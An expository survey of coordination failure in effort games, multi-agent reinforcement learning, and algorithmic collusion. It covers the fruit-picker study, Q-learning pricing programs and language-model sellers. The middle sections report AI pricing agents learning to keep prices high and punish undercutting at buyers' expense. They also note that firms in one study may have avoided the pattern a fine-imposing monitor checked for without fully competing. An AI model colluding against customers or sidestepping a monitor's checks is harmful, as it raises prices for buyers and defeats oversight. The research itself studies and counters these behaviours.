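In a public goods game, a player gets a higher reward by free-riding, whatever the others do. In other tasks, the result depends on the weakest contribution, as when the slowest worker on an assembly line sets the speed of the whole line. A player in such a task benefits from doing little only if somebody else is also doing little.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

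A player wastes 0.10 for each unit of effort above the others' lowest, and saves 0.10 but loses 0.20 for each unit below it. As in the earlier example of pay set by the lowest effort, every effort level that all the players share is therefore an equilibrium, and they all prefer the highest. Economists call it coordination failure when a group is stuck at a lower level.

### Large groups fall to the lowest effort

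Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the experiments, in which groups of 14 to 16 students played up to ten rounds without communicating. The experimenters announced the group's lowest effort after each round. First choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of the students chose an effort of 1.

The students did understand the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

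Pairs did much better if the partners stayed together, with 90% of the players reaching 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner can choose 7 for a few rounds, hoping the partner will follow. In a large group, the other players cannot see one player's high effort because it does not change the announced minimum.

Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), collected results from several experiments with this kind of game:

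| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round 5 | Lowest effort was 1 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Larger groups do worse because the reward depends on the minimum effort. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close a player came to it. Groups of nine settled near their first median instead of falling to the lowest effort, 1, because a single low choice hardly changes a median.

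### Why extra effort looks wasted to a learner

Raising effort by one unit reduces a player's payoff by 0.10 but adds 0.20 if every teammate is already working at least that hard. The extra effort raises the player's expected payoff only if the chance of this is above one half. If each teammate independently works hard enough with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is 90% in a pair but only 23% in a group of 15.

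This problem is worst for independent learners at the start, when they try actions at random. Against one teammate who picks any effort from 1 to 7 with equal probability, the best choice is 4. Against 14 such teammates, in 88% of rounds at least one of them picks 1, so the best choice is 1. Each learner that discovers this and moves to 1 makes high effort even less rewarding for the others.

Effort in a large group can also fall after starting high. Suppose 15 learners all choose 7, except that each picks a random effort in one round out of ten. A learner's 14 teammates then all choose 7 in only 29% of rounds, and its best effort is 4. Once everyone has moved to 4, stopping the random choices does not raise effort again, because 4 is the best choice when everyone else chooses 4. If a learner has only one teammate, who picks randomly just as often, 7 remains its best choice.

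### Moving a group out of low effort

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested whether a temporary bonus could rescue groups that had already failed. Four "employees" each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each earned 200 points, minus 5 per hour of their own effort, plus a bonus for each hour of the group's lowest effort.

The bonus was 6 points for the first ten rounds. With that bonus, an employee who goes from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 points if anyone stays at 0 and gains 10 if all the others also choose 10. To break even, the employee has to be 94% sure that each colleague will choose 10, assuming that they decide independently. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 groups. With a bonus of 14 points, the employee has to be only 71% sure of each colleague.

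When the bonus rose from 6 points to 8, 10 or 14, the lowest effort was higher ten rounds later in 33 of 48 groups. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve. Larger increases worked no better than small ones, and Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase mattered mainly as a signal for everyone to change at the same time. Of the 38 groups that had been at zero, 15 had all four members at 40 hours by the end of those ten rounds, but 11 were still at zero.

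The improvement often lasted after the bonus was cut. Of the eight groups that were above zero when their bonus fell from 14 back to 6, four maintained their effort or recovered it. Van Huyck and colleagues' students, by contrast, returned to low effort as soon as it had a cost again. One likely reason is that when effort is free, players can't learn from each other's choices how hard they will work when it is costly. Brandts and Cooper's employees had paid for their effort throughout, and they could see what all four members chose.

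Visibility seems to matter a great deal. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), employees saw only the lowest effort, and another participant acted as manager after the first ten rounds. When managers could change the bonus but not send messages, the lowest effort averaged only 4.2 hours. Effort was higher when managers could write to employees, and higher still when employees could write back. The most effective messages asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and told employees that they were well paid. The best kinds of message raised managers' profits by more than 30%, while larger bonuses slightly reduced profits. Messages are less reliable in larger groups, where Weber notes that coordination remains difficult even with communication.

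Weber's own solution was to start with small groups and grow them slowly. This kept the minimum effort above 1 in some groups, but only when newcomers knew the group's history. Five groups that began with 12 members all fell to a minimum of 1. Other groups began as pairs and grew to 12, usually by one person at a time. In nine of these, newcomers knew the lowest effort in every earlier round. When these nine groups reached 12 members, the minimum was 7 in three, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In three further groups, newcomers did not know the history, and the minimum fell to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

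People can also build large groups themselves. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and merge them in a version of the game that favoured larger groups. Most communities ended up with large groups whose members made a high effort. Small groups established a norm of high effort first, and players who had doubted it joined in later.

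### The same trap with a common reward

In the minimum-effort game, each player's own effort is deducted from their reward. The trap can remain even without this deduction, when every agent receives the full team reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with two Q-learning agents, A and B, that act at the same time. In their "climbing game", each agent has three actions, here called high, medium and low. The table gives the reward that both agents receive.

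| | B plays high | B plays medium | B plays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays high** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays medium** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays low** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The highest reward is 11, when both agents play high. But while B is still choosing at random, A averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.3, from playing high, −7.7 from medium and 3.7 from low. Low also gives B its best average, 1.7, so both agents drift towards low, which gives a reward of 5 when both play it.

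As the agents experiment less, their rewards can partly recover. If each agent divides its experiments equally between its other two actions, B does better with medium once A plays low in more than about 92% of rounds, because medium yields 6 against low. Once B plays medium in more than about 95% of rounds, A does better with medium too, and both receive 7. They stop there because if either agent alone switches to high, both receive −30. To reach 11, they would have to switch together.

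Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. An agent judges each action by its average result across everything its teammates do, so it prefers an action that is tolerable with many of their choices to one that is excellent only with the right choice. More accurate averages would not help, because low effort is the best reply to a partner that acts at random.

The risk grows with the penalty for a mismatch. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two of the three actions give a reward of 10 if both agents choose the same one, but a penalty if one agent chooses the first and the other chooses the second. The third action is safe, but it gives a reward of only 2, and only if both agents choose it. Against a partner who chooses at random, the safe action has the highest average reward once the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 100, agents are virtually certain to settle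 on the safe action, and with smaller penalties they get the reward of 10 more often.

Seeing the partner's actions did not solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents still chose by averaging those values, weighted by how often the partner had taken each action, so they behaved much like independent learners.

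### Optimistic and lenient learning

One remedy is for each agent to give less weight to bad results, assuming that a teammate's experiment probably caused them. The most optimistic version, distributed Q-learning, never lowers a Q-value. In the climbing game, each agent's Q-value for high reaches 11, the best reward it has seen for that action, and its Q-value for medium reaches 7, so both agents choose high.

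Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It lowers Q-values, but more slowly than it raises them. If the learning rate is 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, A's Q-values against a random partner settle around 6.7 for high and 5.4 for low, so A now favours high. Lenient learning instead ignores many low rewards early on, when teammates are experimenting most, and fewer later.

Optimism can also help in the minimum-effort game. Against 14 random teammates, an effort of 2 earns an average of 0.62, less than the certain 0.70 from an effort of 1. But an effort of 2 earns 0.80 in the 12% of rounds when nobody else chooses 1, and an optimistic learner would base its choice on those rounds. It could not go directly to 7, because it would almost never see all 14 teammates choose 7 in the same round.

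These rules mislead agents when good results come from luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 20 in one round out of ten and nothing otherwise, whatever the teammates do. Its average reward is 2, but distributed Q-learning values it at 20, and the hysteretic learner above values it at about 10.5. Both would choose it over a guaranteed 7. A lenient learner can correct this mistake as its leniency fades, but if it fades while teammates are still experimenting heavily, the learner can fall back into the original trap. An optimistic agent also does badly with a teammate that does not adapt. If its partner always plays medium, an agent that once received 11 for high may keep playing high and receiving −30.

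Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace such rules of thumb with a formula that has an adjustable degree of optimism, β. For a single round, an action's value is (1/β) ln(average of e^(βr)), where r is the reward. The exponential gives large rewards more weight, and as β approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average. If B chooses at random in the climbing game, β = 0.1 gives A a value of 3.0 for high and 4.0 for low, so a little optimism may not be enough to make A prefer high. With β = 0.5, high is worth 8.8 and low 4.8.

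Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the best meeting point carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed. Ordinary learners mostly settled at a safer but worse point, and optimistic learners at the best one. The benefit was much smaller when two agents balanced a ball on a table. The most optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning, and these gaps are smaller than the variation between ordinary Q-learning runs. The learning rule that works from sampled experience also assumes that the same actions always lead to the same next situation, so it ignores one way that luck can mislead a learner.

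Optimism suits teammates that learn together, since each can expect the others to improve. For agents that must work with new partners, *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) instead makes them more cautious.

A designer can also remove the safe alternative from the task. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Many practice tasks include one by accident, as when a single agent in a simulated kitchen can cook and deliver every meal. The paper's task generator uses a solver to check how much cooperation each layout requires, so a designer can train and test agents on layouts that no agent can complete alone.

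## Fruit pickers and pricing algorithms that stopped competing

Players stuck at low effort in the minimum-effort game would all gain if everyone worked harder, whereas rivals for a fixed pool would all gain if everyone worked less, at the expense of an employer or customers. The rivals have trouble doing this because each can take a larger share by working hard while the others hold back.

### Pickers who shared a fixed wage bill

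Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied workers on a fruit farm whose employer changed the pay rule partway through the season. At first, pay depended on how much each worker picked compared with the others in the same field that day:

hourly pay = w × (the worker's kilograms per hour ÷ the field's average kilograms per hour)

Here w is a wage the employer fixed in advance. The employer later paid a piece rate, a set amount per kilogram.

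The first rule in effect splits a fixed pool in proportion to output. If 40 people work in a field, the employer pays a total of 40w an hour however much they pick. If all 40 have been picking the same amount and one starts picking 1% more, that worker's pay rises by about 0.975% and everyone else's falls by about 0.025%. If all 40 pick half as much, their pay stays the same. Under a piece rate, picking an extra kilogram doesn't reduce anyone else's pay, and a worker who picks half as much earns half as much.

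The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under the other pay rule. But if a kilogram earned workers the same amount under both rules, those who cared only about that day's pay would have had almost the same reason to pick quickly under either.

Two other findings suggest that the pay rule caused the difference between the two halves of the season, which could otherwise reflect better fields or more practice. Under relative pay, workers held back more when their friends worked alongside them, while under piece rates it made no difference who was nearby. Workers also held back only where they could watch one another. Relative pay did not slow them down when they picked a type of fruit that grew on shrubs tall enough to hide them from their neighbours.

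Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure altruism, because picking fast behind a tall shrub hurts friends just as much as picking fast in view. Because the workers' restraint depended on being seen, it looks more like tacit collusion, in which workers go slowly because the others do and would notice if they sped up. Output records cannot show what would have happened to a worker who sped up, so the threat of punishment remains an inference. The piece rate removed the problem without any attempt to break up friendships or stop workers from watching each other, because picking fast no longer harmed anyone else.

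### When restraint pays in a repeated contest

Self-interested rivals can also keep their spending low if they meet repeatedly. In the earlier contest for a pool of 16, four agents each spend 3 and net 1 when they play once. If they each spend 0.3 instead, each still receives 4 but nets 3.7. An agent that decides to spend more gains most by spending about 2.9, which wins 76% of the pool and nets 9.3 in that round. If the other three then spend 3 in every later round, all four net 1 each time.

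Whether breaking ranks is worthwhile depends on how much an agent values later rewards. Let δ be the weight on a reward one round away, so that a reward two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. Holding back forever is worth 3.7/(1 − δ). Breaking ranks is worth 9.3 now plus δ/(1 − δ) later. Holding back is at least as good when

3.7 ≥ 9.3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 5.6/8.3, or about 0.68.

The weight can include the chance that there is another round. If everyone knows which round is last, no one has a reason to show restraint in that round, so no one has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the public goods game.

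Moderate restraint is easier to maintain. If each agent spends 1 instead of 0.3, an agent that deviates nets only 5.1, and δ need only reach 0.52. Restraint is harder to maintain when agents are slow to detect deviations. If rivals spending 0.3 take two rounds to notice a deviation, δ must be at least 0.82, and if they take ten rounds, it must be at least 0.96.

Larger groups also need more patience. Suppose n agents spend almost nothing on a pool of V, so each nets V/n. An agent that spends more takes nearly all of V once, but afterwards everyone nets V/n². Keeping spending low then requires δ to be at least n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two agents, 0.8 for four and 0.999 for a thousand.

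Meeting these thresholds makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Spending 3 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated contest, and a learning program might reach either equilibrium or neither.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Sellers in a market face a similar choice. A seller that cuts its price earns less per sale but takes customers from its rivals, much as an agent in the contest puts in effort to enlarge its share. A seller that charges a high price is therefore holding back, and buyers pay more as a result.

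Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The cheaper product sold more, but the more expensive one still had some buyers. Each program chose among 15 prices based on both sellers' prices in the previous round, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. They set prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session normally ended when the price with the highest Q-value had not changed for either program in any situation for 100,000 rounds, which typically took several hundred thousand rounds or more.

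Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is the profit if the sellers set prices jointly, as a monopolist would. If each seller would earn 10 under competition and 20 under joint pricing, an average profit of 18 is a profit gain of 80%. The programs' average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and speeds of experimentation the researchers tried.

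Sellers can earn high profits by mistake, so the researchers also tested whether the programs punished price cuts. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable after accounting for the rival's reaction. On average, the cuts lowered the discounted profits of the program forced to make them by 3% to 4%.

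This punishment was milder than the permanent one in the contest calculation. Programs that still experiment could not sustain collusion with a permanent punishment, because the first random price cut would end it. After small forced cuts, both programs set prices below the one the researchers had imposed, which they would not have done if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

Two controls support the view that the programs had learned to collude. Punishment requires memory, and it deters only a program that values later rewards. Programs without memory had a small profit gain. When programs had memory but gave later rewards little weight (δ = 0.35), the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could produce a gain of about 12%. The gain rose slightly at even lower δ, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

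In the most closely studied setting, each program's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's in about half of the sessions. The average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%, so neither program could have earned much more, on average, by changing its own strategy.

### High prices without learned punishment

Other programs stop competing without learning to punish each other. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that even short-sighted Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds can cooperate for long periods. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling, and it arises because a Q-learner updates the value of an action only when it takes that action.

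A contest with two agents shows how this can happen. Suppose each can spend either 0.3 or 4 to compete for the pool of 16. The table gives one agent's net reward.

| | Rival spends 0.3 | Rival spends 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent spends 0.3** | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| **Agent spends 4** | 10.9 | 4.0 |

Spending 4 is the dominant strategy because it always earns 3.2 more. Suppose both agents have been spending 0.3, which they value at 7.7, and they value spending 4 at 7.4. Their learning rate is 0.1, and they give no weight to later rewards.

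Agent A now experiments by spending 4. It earns 10.9, so its value for spending 4 rises to 7.75. Agent B earns only 0.8, and its value for spending 0.3 falls to 7.0. Both now prefer to spend 4, but each earns just 4 when both do so. After five rounds, including the experiment, the value of spending 4 has dropped to between 6.7 and 6.8 for both agents. Each has spent 0.3 against a competing rival only once, so that action still has a value of 7.0. Both therefore go back to spending 0.3, which now earns them 7.7 a round, so its value climbs again.

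The agents return to restraint because their estimate of its value still largely reflects rounds in which the rival was also restrained. They rarely try restraint while the rival is competing, so they do not learn how little it earns in that case.

An observer could easily mistake this episode for punishment. Agent A earned 23.7 over the five rounds instead of the 38.5 it would have earned without the experiment. A price war and an unprofitable breach therefore don't prove that the agents learned a collusive strategy. Calvano and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because the programs reacted while their strategies were fixed. If learning stopped, the two agents here would not react to a breach, because they have no memory of it.

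Keeping the estimates for both actions up to date prevents coupling. If each agent also calculated what the other action would have earned in each round, the estimated advantage of spending 4 would move towards 3.2, whatever the rival did. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms which update all their estimates at the same speed learn to avoid dominated strategies. They also found coupling in a model of keyword auctions, where advertisers came to bid only on the keywords they valued most and left the rest to rivals. The auctioneer could prevent this by giving bidders enough feedback to learn from.

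Abada and Lambin proposed a related explanation, that the programs experiment too little. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites their suggestion that forcing programs to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level.

However, some of Calvano and colleagues' results show the opposite. When they gave three sellers more experimentation and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64% to about 75%. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later replied to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They attribute that disagreement to whether programs explore randomly or mechanically, and maintain that programs exploring at random learn genuine collusion.

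These findings are compatible if the programs differ in what they can learn. Through exploration, a program without memory learns that a price cut is profitable, while a program with memory can learn that its rival will retaliate. More exploration could therefore lower prices among programs without memory and raise them among programs with it.

Random shocks can mislead learners in a similar way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated programs that traded a financial asset. In such markets, informed traders' orders move the price against them, so they earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. Hadfield and Koh report that bad luck could teach a program to avoid aggressive trading. The program then rarely traded aggressively, so it had little chance to correct its estimate of how profitable that was. Bad luck with cautious trading had a less lasting effect, presumably because the program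 kept trading cautiously and saw better results later. All the programs could end up trading cautiously without any of them enforcing it.

### A fixed pricing rule against a learner

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can be high even when sellers pursue profit and make no explicit threats. In their model, one seller adopts a "no-regret" learning program. Over time, such a program earns on average at least as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then chooses its own pricing rule, knowing it will face this program.

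Suppose neither seller has any costs, all buyers take the lower price, and the highest price they will pay is 1. Ordinary competition would drive the price close to zero. Instead, the second seller picks its price at random each round, charging 0.50 in 49% of rounds and 1 in the rest, and never reacts to its rival. The learner can charge 0.49 and always sell, or charge 0.99 and sell only in the 51% of rounds when its rival charges 1. It earns an average of 0.505 a round at the higher price, compared with 0.49 at the lower price, so it settles on 0.99. The second seller then sells only when it charges 0.50, and earns an average of 0.245 a round. Buyers pay 0.75 on average.

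The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging 0.98, but the learner would then undercut it, and prices would start to fall. The learner's ordinary adjustment thus helps discourage this, as a threat would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay at a substantial fraction of the monopoly level for any no-regret learner, as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They also find pairs of programs that keep prices near the monopoly level, although neither program encodes a threat and neither seller would gain by switching to another program.

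This result complicates the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the term only when rewards and punishments sustain the high price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, but notes Hartline's argument that some high prices come from one seller's behaviour alone. Buyers pay the same whether or not threats sustain the price, but a ban on threats would stop only the cases that depend on them.

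### Language models that hold back

Unlike Q-learners, which start with no information about markets, language models are trained on text about price wars and cartels, so they may compete less on price within a few rounds.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this in markets of four sellers, each lasting 200 rounds. Each seller was a low-cost language model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention coordination or rivals' strategies. It had access to everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and could write itself a short plan.

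The results depended heavily on the model. Four copies of Claude reached 79% on Calvano and colleagues' profit measure, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT showed no profit gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where the sellers lost more from departing customers than they gained from higher prices. A low profit gain can therefore result from overpricing as well as from competition.

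When Lee mixed the models, Gemini set the highest prices and the others charged a few cents less. DeepSeek earned the most from the high prices, followed by Claude and then Gemini. Once a market had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Gemini's continued high prices seem to have mattered more than any consistent punishment of undercutting.

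Other researchers use Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In these markets, holding back means producing less. In one set of experiments in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), the four largest firms produced less than in equilibrium, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the equilibrium level. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, free-rode on their restraint by producing more than in equilibrium, and it made over twice its equilibrium profit.

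The researchers interpret this as intentional collusion, because the market would have reached equilibrium within six steps if every firm had switched to best replies. This shows that the equilibrium was easy to reach by calculation, but not that the models had done the calculation or would have punished a large firm for expanding.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied the setting closest to the contest for a fixed pool. Their agents bid for a resource, received shares in proportion to their bids, and paid what they bid. With two agents and a resource worth 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and nets 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each nets 0.9.

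How the agents played depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents told to consider only the current round converged on the equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. A third group was told that everyone would gain if all the bids fell together, and was advised to match low bids and punish high ones. These agents cut their bids and approached the best joint result, which shows that they could carry out a collusive plan when the prompt supplied most of it.

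The same researchers tested retaliation in a two-firm Cournot game. The two agents moved from the equilibrium output of 5 to the jointly best 3.75 within five rounds. When the researchers made one firm expand to 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first firm cut back sharply. Cooperation also faded near the known final round, and in that round the agent played its best reply. The repeated-contest calculation predicts this pattern for players who hold back only while they have future rewards to protect.

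### Fines and written bans

A designer who wants the models to compete can forbid collusion or make it unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in markets with two firms and two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers tested three language models, in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each set of rules.

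Without any rules, 50% of the markets ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably improve this. In the third version, a program monitored the firms' output and could warn them, fine them or suspend them from the market. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of markets in this version.

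The payoffs in the contest may explain why the size of the fine matters. An agent that nets 3.7 by holding back keeps 2.4 after a 35% fine, still more than the 1 it would net by competing. After a 75% fine it keeps only 0.9, so competing becomes the better choice.

The monitoring program checked for specialised firms and concentrated products, the same signs the researchers used to score collusion. Some firms may therefore have avoided the pattern that triggered fines without competing fully in other ways. Even so, the models in the experiment changed their behaviour when the consequences changed, but did not reliably do so when only the instructions changed.

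### Learners that keep competing

Many learning rules do not lead to restraint. Suppose the four agents in the contest for 16 all spend the same amount, x, and each adjusts its spending in small steps in whichever direction raises its own net reward. An agent's net reward changes with its own spending at a rate of 3/x − 1, which is 9 when everyone spends 0.3, 2 when everyone spends 1, and zero when everyone spends 3. The agents therefore raise their spending to the competitive level of 3 even if they start close to zero. Ghosh and Goldberg proved that identical contestants also reach the competitive level when they jump straight to their best replies.

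Both kinds of learner consider only their current reward, so future punishment can't deter them. Spontaneous coupling doesn't affect them either, because they calculate the effect of a change from current conditions, not from an old estimate.

Similar results hold in other markets. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite proofs that no-regret and policy-gradient learners can converge to the equilibrium of a Cournot market under suitable conditions. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a simple market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. They proved that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use a common type of no-regret program, which favours the prices with the best average results so far. This result may not extend to more complicated markets.

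The same type of learner can therefore end up with low prices against a copy of itself and high prices against a rival committed to a fixed rule. A firm or regulator that tests a pricing program only against copies could miss the high prices.

Creators who share a platform's fixed revenue pool in proportion to their audiences are in a contest like the one for 16. If a thousand similar creators all made almost no effort, each would have to value the next round at least 0.999 times as much as the current one to keep from working harder, even if the others noticed immediately. Low effort in such a large group is therefore unlikely to be collusion enforced by punishment.

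### The number of rivals and what they can see

Collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but less so for learning programs than for people. Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain of 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four or more, although some recent experiments have found more. The gain for programs also fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random. In that case, punishments for price cuts were mild, and a sizeable fraction of the cuts were profitable.

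Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because researchers usually cannot inspect the software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with programs learning not to undercut each other, but it does not show whether they punish price cuts or have simply failed to try them enough.

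When agents hold back in response to what their rivals do, it matters whether they can see those rivals' actions. Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two language models cooperated when each could see every other agent's action. When the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative result. They could calculate their own payoffs from the total, but could not identify which rival had stopped cooperating. The fruit pickers likewise stopped holding back when tall shrubs hid their neighbours.

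Hiding rivals' actions would not always help. The programs in the spontaneous-coupling model cannot remember what their rivals did, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji's traders had only noisy prices to infer it from, yet both could learn to compete less. Both need better information about what they would earn by competing. In an auction, the auctioneer could tell losing bidders what bid would have won, but this would also help colluding bidders notice when one of them starts competing.

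## Deep reinforcement learning teams with one shared reward

Some agents trained on a shared reward learn to do almost nothing, even though their interests don't conflict and they have no motive to free-ride. The fruit pickers and pricing programs, by contrast, had a reason to hold back, because each one's gain came at the others' expense.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" for such a team member. The researchers, most of them at Google's DeepMind, used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates Q-values from what an agent observes. This helps when there are too many situations to store a separate Q-value for each.

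### Two agents in a maze

The researchers built small maze games for two agents. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side, and both received every point that either of them scored.

In Fetch, both agents started on the same side of the map, with items to collect on the far side. The team scored 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, so the agents did best by taking turns. In Switch, they started at opposite ends, and each scored a point by reaching the other end. If they met in a corridor, one had to back out. Both games had an open map, a map with one corridor and a map with two.

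In Checkers, a wall of lemons blocked the way to some apples. The team gained 10 points for each apple the first agent ate and lost 10 for each lemon. It gained or lost only 1 point when the second agent ate one. The team did best when the second agent ate the lemons in the way, losing a few points so that the first could reach the apples.

The researchers compared several ways of learning from the team's points. Independent learners each had their own network and treated the team's points as their own reward. A centralized learner saw what both agents saw and chose both actions at once, from 64 possible pairs. The researchers' own method, value decomposition, gave each agent a network and trained the networks so that their outputs added up to the team's expected reward.

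Each design had ten training runs of 50,000 episodes on each task. Value decomposition did much better than independent learning or centralized control. The centralized learner consistently failed on fairly simple tasks, and in one experiment it learned to use one agent while leaving the other idle. Free-riding cannot explain the idle agent, because a single program controlled both agents and received the whole reward.

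Value decomposition did not always prevent laziness. In Fetch with one corridor, one agent still became lazy when the two agents had separate networks. The pair learned the task perfectly when they shared one network and each received a label identifying its role. But sharing a network caused problems in Checkers, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

### Why an agent stops exploring

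Sunehag and colleagues explain that once one agent has learned something useful, the other agent's exploration disrupts it and lowers the team's reward. Suppose agent A has mastered Fetch with one corridor and earns the team 8 points per trip, while agent B still moves almost at random. If B enters the corridor, it completes its own trip 5% of the time but ruins A's trip half of the time. On average, entering adds 0.4 points from B's trips and loses 4 from A's, so the team gets 4.4 points instead of 8, and B learns to stay out.

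If B were as skilled as A and they took turns, the team would earn 16 in the same time. B would need practice to become that skilled, but its practice now disrupts A and lowers the shared reward. Practising earlier, while A was still failing, would have disrupted little. A small early lead for one agent can therefore leave the other permanently idle.

The same thing can happen in a two-player soccer team rewarded for goals, an example that Sunehag and colleagues take from Matthew Hausknecht's doctoral thesis. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, and it learns not to shoot. Its effort looks bad because of its own lack of skill, even though its partner is competent, whereas in the climbing game high effort looked bad because the partner was acting at random.

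Holding A's behaviour fixed helps to identify why B is idle. If A would make way for a skilled B, B could raise the reward by working, so its idleness is a failure of learning. If A has never learned to make way, even a skilled B would collide with it, and both agents would have to change together to raise the reward, as in a coordination failure.

An agent can also become lazy because it receives rewards it did not help produce. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had four agents hunt two prey. Two hunters were enough for a capture, but all four received the reward, so an agent that wandered elsewhere could learn to keep doing so. The researchers then rewarded an agent for a capture only if it had seen prey just beforehand. Agents learned the task sooner and took a larger part in the hunt. With a similar rule in a tree-cutting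 game, independent learners eventually performed as well as a centrally trained team, which they had not done without it.

The researchers wrote these rules using their knowledge of each game. Under these rules, a hunter that had helped earlier but no longer saw the prey would get no credit. A neural network used to detect which agents had caused a reward agreed with the handwritten rules in only 68% of cases in the first game and 67% in the second. Most of its errors gave credit to agents that had not earned it.

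### How noise grows with the number of teammates

A shared reward also becomes harder to learn from as the team grows. Suppose one of an agent's two actions adds d more to the team reward than the other. Its N − 1 teammates are also experimenting, and each adds independent noise with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Because the noise is independent, the variances add, and the teammates' total noise has variance (N − 1)σ².

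If the agent tries each action m times and compares the average rewards, the variance of the difference is 2(N − 1)σ²/m. Its square root is the typical error. For the real gap d to be twice the typical error, the agent must try each action

m = 8(N − 1)σ²/d²

times. If d and σ are both 1, that means 8 trials with one teammate, 80 with ten and 800 with a hundred.

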